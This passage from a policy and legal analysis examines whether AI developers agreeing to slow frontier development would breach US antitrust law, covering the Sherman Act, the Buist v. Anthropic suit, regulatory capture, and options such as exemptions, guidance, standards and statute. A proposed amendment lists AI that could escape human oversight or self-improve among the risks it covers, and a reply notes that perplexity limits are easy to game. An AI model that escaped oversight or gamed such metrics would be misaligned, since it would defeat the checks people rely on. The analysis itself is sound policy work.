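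This waiting period would apply to internal use, which most rules on public release do not cover. If a developer builds a new model every six months, the wait would add at most two to three months to each generation, and probably less, because staff could keep working with the older model. During the wait, testers could look for dangerous behaviour before the new model began to influence its successor.

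On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a score of 10 is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

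Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so the limit might change how laboratories compete without slowing them down.

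Companies need to agree on a measurable limit, because nobody can check a promise to "slow down" that doesn't include a number. But a precise limit is also easier for a plaintiff to present in court as an agreement to restrict products.

### Why an agreement to slow down is legally suspect

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, meaning they condemn them without considering any justification. These include price-fixing and agreements between competitors to limit output, since limiting output leaves customers with less choice and usually raises prices. Felstead, a researcher on antitrust and AI, argues that a court could put a coordinated pause in this category because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

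Rivals can also break the law by agreeing to hold back improvements. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution, and they settled the case without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers who agreed to slow down would say that, unlike the carmakers, they were withholding technology that endangers the public. But courts are suspicious of such agreements because they spare companies the expense of keeping up with one another.

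#### The rule of reason

Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their effects on competition. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can then show that the agreement also helps competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would bring the same benefit.

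If four developers adopted the same test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and each published its results, a court would probably allow it, because customers could compare the models more easily and each company would still choose its own release date. If the four instead agreed not to release any new models for six months, the only benefit to customers would be protection from a danger that might never appear.

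#### Safety as a defence

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, is the main obstacle to a safety defence. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete for work on price. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The court called this defence a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so companies couldn't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

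Developers defending an AI pause would make an argument uncomfortably similar to the engineers', telling a judge that competition makes them release unsafe products. They could try to show that safer models attract customers and so enlarge the market, but this works best for ordinary faults that customers notice. The worst harms from AI would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the company. As those harms to outsiders grow, the case for a pause gets stronger, but it becomes harder to describe the benefit as something that competition would bring to customers.

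A court might still treat AI differently. Felstead suggests that judges could be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that only a failed safety test can trigger, because the possible harm is catastrophic and widespread. But a company's lawyers must consider the years of litigation before any such ruling. A successful private plaintiff can collect three times its actual losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

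#### How the design changes the risk

Felstead applies this law to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, testers examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, which stop work on similar models. They all resume work once the developer has dealt with the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

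The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement. The risk is greatest if they all sign a contract promising to stop. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with an independent auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. This is easier to defend than a joint contract, but one company's product would still come off the market because another company failed a test.

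Firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more trustworthy, but also legally dangerous, because they would help to prove that the companies had an agreement. A vague understanding is safer in court, but it would give each company less reason to believe that the others were keeping to it.

The uncertainty affects more modest cooperation too. A researcher who finds a weakness that a rival's model probably shares may want to warn the rival before an attacker discovers it. According to the legal website Just Security, the law isn't clear enough for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts directly, and a slow legal review can deter researchers from asking. Small start-ups are least able to afford such reviews.

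### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's essay. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged coordination.

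The complaint relies on what the executives said in public and cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. The plaintiffs quote Amodei's remark about a waiver to show that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait for one to show that they went ahead anyway. The day after Altman's statement, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

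Lehane's remark is probably the most useful to the plaintiffs, because it describes contact between rivals and not just similar opinions. But the plaintiffs need evidence that the rivals agreed to release models later, which is different from working together on safety tests. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, because rivals may lawfully do the same thing if each decides independently. Two firms that slowed down in the way Fudenberg and Koh describe, each watching the other, could have a good defence.

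The plaintiffs may find it even harder to show a loss. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after the alleged deal, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was also on sale by then. A subscriber who claims damages has to show that these models would have been better or arrived sooner if the executives had said nothing. The plaintiffs would need to show only a threat of harm to obtain an order against future coordination.

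The case is less than three months old. The published accounts describe allegations, and no court is known to have ruled on them.

The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies determine how safe it is. The plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, and antitrust law generally protects such lobbying, even for rules that would hurt a competitor. The dispute is therefore largely about who should decide how fast to develop AI. The suit has already given companies a reason to say less, because an executive who openly asks whether a safety agreement is legal can now expect the question to appear in a complaint.

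### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies they regulate, for example by keeping out new rivals. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, raised this worry three days after Amodei's essay appeared. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations would protect them from challengers. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving his own opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Still, Ferguson heads one of the two federal agencies that would enforce antitrust law against an agreement to slow down.

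Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. This goes further than the narrow waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay. According to Law360, the Trump administration has described the request as "moat-digging". In business, a moat is a barrier that protects a company from competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Outside the administration, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

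The companies would have something to gain from a slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. If every developer released new models half as often, each model would earn money for twice as long before a better one replaced it. Developers could also spend less on training while their customers kept paying. Expensive audits would also help established companies, because start-ups would find them harder to afford. Companies could therefore propose the same delay whether they sincerely wanted safety or wanted to form a cartel, and the proposal alone wouldn't be enough to tell which.

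The companies' defenders can reply that the danger can be real even if the companies' motives are selfish. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down only to protect their own profits, and the public is safer as a result. Several of Amodei's proposals would also burden Anthropic. Officials could block its training runs, and the waiting period would apply whenever it built a much stronger model, which a leading developer does more often than a follower. Regulatory capture can also produce weak rules, as when a company persuades the government to accept voluntary promises without penalties.

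The details of a rule are better evidence of whether it protects leading companies than the motives of its proposers. A limit on capability would stop the leader first and let followers catch up, so it would be an odd way for the leader to protect its position. A rule that slowed everyone by the same amount would preserve the current ranking, which suits Anthropic and OpenAI. Expensive requirements do less harm to newcomers if they apply only above a high threshold of revenue or computing power, as the main duties in California's law do. A challenger that reached the threshold would still face the full cost just as it became a serious rival.

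Ferguson's worry about combining regulation with an exemption is reasonable. A published regulation lets companies compete on everything it doesn't cover, and outsiders can challenge it. An exemption lets the companies decide among themselves what to restrict. Together, the two could keep newcomers out and free the remaining companies from competing with one another.

### Exemption, guidance, standards or a rule

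On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published answers from antitrust specialists across the political spectrum to a question about AI companies agreeing to slow or coordinate new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. The Chamber is a business lobby and quotes only seven answers, so they are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

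This table compares the main options under US law.

| Option | Could it cover an agreed delay? | Could customers still sue? | Would it bind a developer that refuses to join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption, as drafted in Congress | Yes, after notice to the government | Yes, but the companies would have a special defence | No |
| Guidance or a business review letter | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Shared technical standard | Hardly, if it sets dates instead of tests | Yes | No, unless customers or a law demand it |
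| Rule imposed by government | Yes | Probably without success | Yes |

#### An exemption

Members of Congress were working on an antitrust exemption before Amodei asked for one. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July contains an amendment by Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican. It would protect companies that share information about serious AI security risks, as well as exchanges between companies that want to reduce those risks by delaying or limiting the development, training or release of AI.

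The amendment covers AI that could help build weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons, disrupt critical infrastructure, escape human oversight, or improve itself in a way that could lead to any of these. It also covers the theft of AI by hostile states. Before coordinating a delay, the companies would have to tell the Attorney General in writing which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction would go, but they wouldn't need approval.

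The protection is weaker than it sounds, because companies that were sued would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that safety was their exclusive purpose, with no more than an insubstantial part of the exchange serving anything else. A delay that also saves money could be hard to defend, and a case like *Buist* could still reach a court. It is also unclear whether the protection covers the delay itself. The wording protects the exchange of "information or assistance" to coordinate a delay, and companies might have to argue in court that this includes delaying.

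A House version, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would require notice to the FTC as well. Either the FTC or the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the cooperation. The companies would lose their protection if officials determined they were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". This is a useful check on disguised cartels, but a company couldn't be sure of the exemption if officials already suspected its motives. The notices would also stay secret, so customers might never learn that rivals had agreed to hold back a product.

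In late July, Schiff, Banks and two members of the House introduced a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) presented it mainly as a way to fight distillation attacks by foreign adversaries. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a page from a physics organisation's tracker of science legislation, lists no action on the bill after its introduction in the Senate. Sharing warnings about attackers is much easier to defend than a joint delay. In 2015 Congress gave companies a similar exemption for sharing cyber threat information.

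The president also has an older power, under the Defense Production Act, to approve voluntary agreements between competitors that serve national defence. Members of these agreements get a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. To use it for AI, officials would have to argue that slower development strengthens national defence, and an administration that wants to win the race seems unlikely to do that.

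#### Guidance and review letters

Guidance would be quicker and easier to change. The FTC and the Justice Department have opened a joint inquiry into guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several respondents asked for clearer protection for AI safety work. Felstead wants the agencies to say when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason instead of condemning it automatically. A company can also request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge the company's plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions.

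One of the Chamber's experts stressed that the replies would have to be prompt. The agencies can do this if they want to. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about Covid-19 projects within seven days, and the Justice Department cleared a plan by medical distributors in early April.

A letter doesn't bind courts, states or private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have prevented *Buist*. It also can't change the Supreme Court's decision about the engineers. One expert objected that officials have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against public safety, and that doing so could lead them to consider many other social and economic goals unrelated to competition. Guidance therefore works well for shared tests and warnings, where the companies still compete, but poorly for an agreement to stop.

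Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room to work together on safety than the debate about a waiver suggests. That seems right for most of what they do together. Companies that blame antitrust law for not cooperating should be able to say which plan they took to the agencies and what the agencies answered.

#### Shared standards

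Another of the Chamber's experts thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with the safety problem under existing law. These organisations write common technical rules for products like electrical wiring, and US law treats their standard-setting more leniently than ordinary agreements between competitors. An AI standard could specify how to test a model for cyber capabilities and how securely to store its weights.

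Companies have used industry standards to shut out competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, packed a fire-safety association's meeting with people who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to grant them immunity from an antitrust claim. An AI standard that only the largest developers could meet would raise the same suspicion of shutting out competitors, so universities, customers and smaller developers would need real votes in setting it.

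A standard also does little to slow developers down, since they can run the required tests faster and still try to be first. In Gan's model of the race, extra safety work reduced the danger, but developers responded by putting more computing power into capability research. A standard could slow the race only if its tests took a fixed time or many models failed them, and the companies would then have to answer the charge that they had written a delay into a technical document.

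#### A rule from the government

A government rule avoids most of the antitrust problem. Felstead points out that if a law requires developers to stop when a model passes a dangerous threshold, a company that obeys isn't conspiring with anyone. The rule would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate, which an antitrust exemption cannot do. In the low-risk case of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms would race even though the public might lose far more than they do, and only an outside authority could hold them back.

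The legal risk of Amodei's waiting period depends on who imposes it. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed among themselves to wait 90 days before using a much stronger model in their research, a plaintiff could call it an agreement to limit innovation. If Congress required the same wait, the companies would have no agreement to defend, and officials could inspect their internal models to check compliance. Those inspections would also deal with the secrecy that makes pacing unstable.

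The drawback is that officials have to choose the threshold and the length of the delay with less information than the companies have. If they choose badly, the mistake affects every American developer at once, while foreign developers may carry on. Congress could limit the damage by making the law expire after two or three years unless renewed, and by letting the technical agency shorten the delay when tests found nothing. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.
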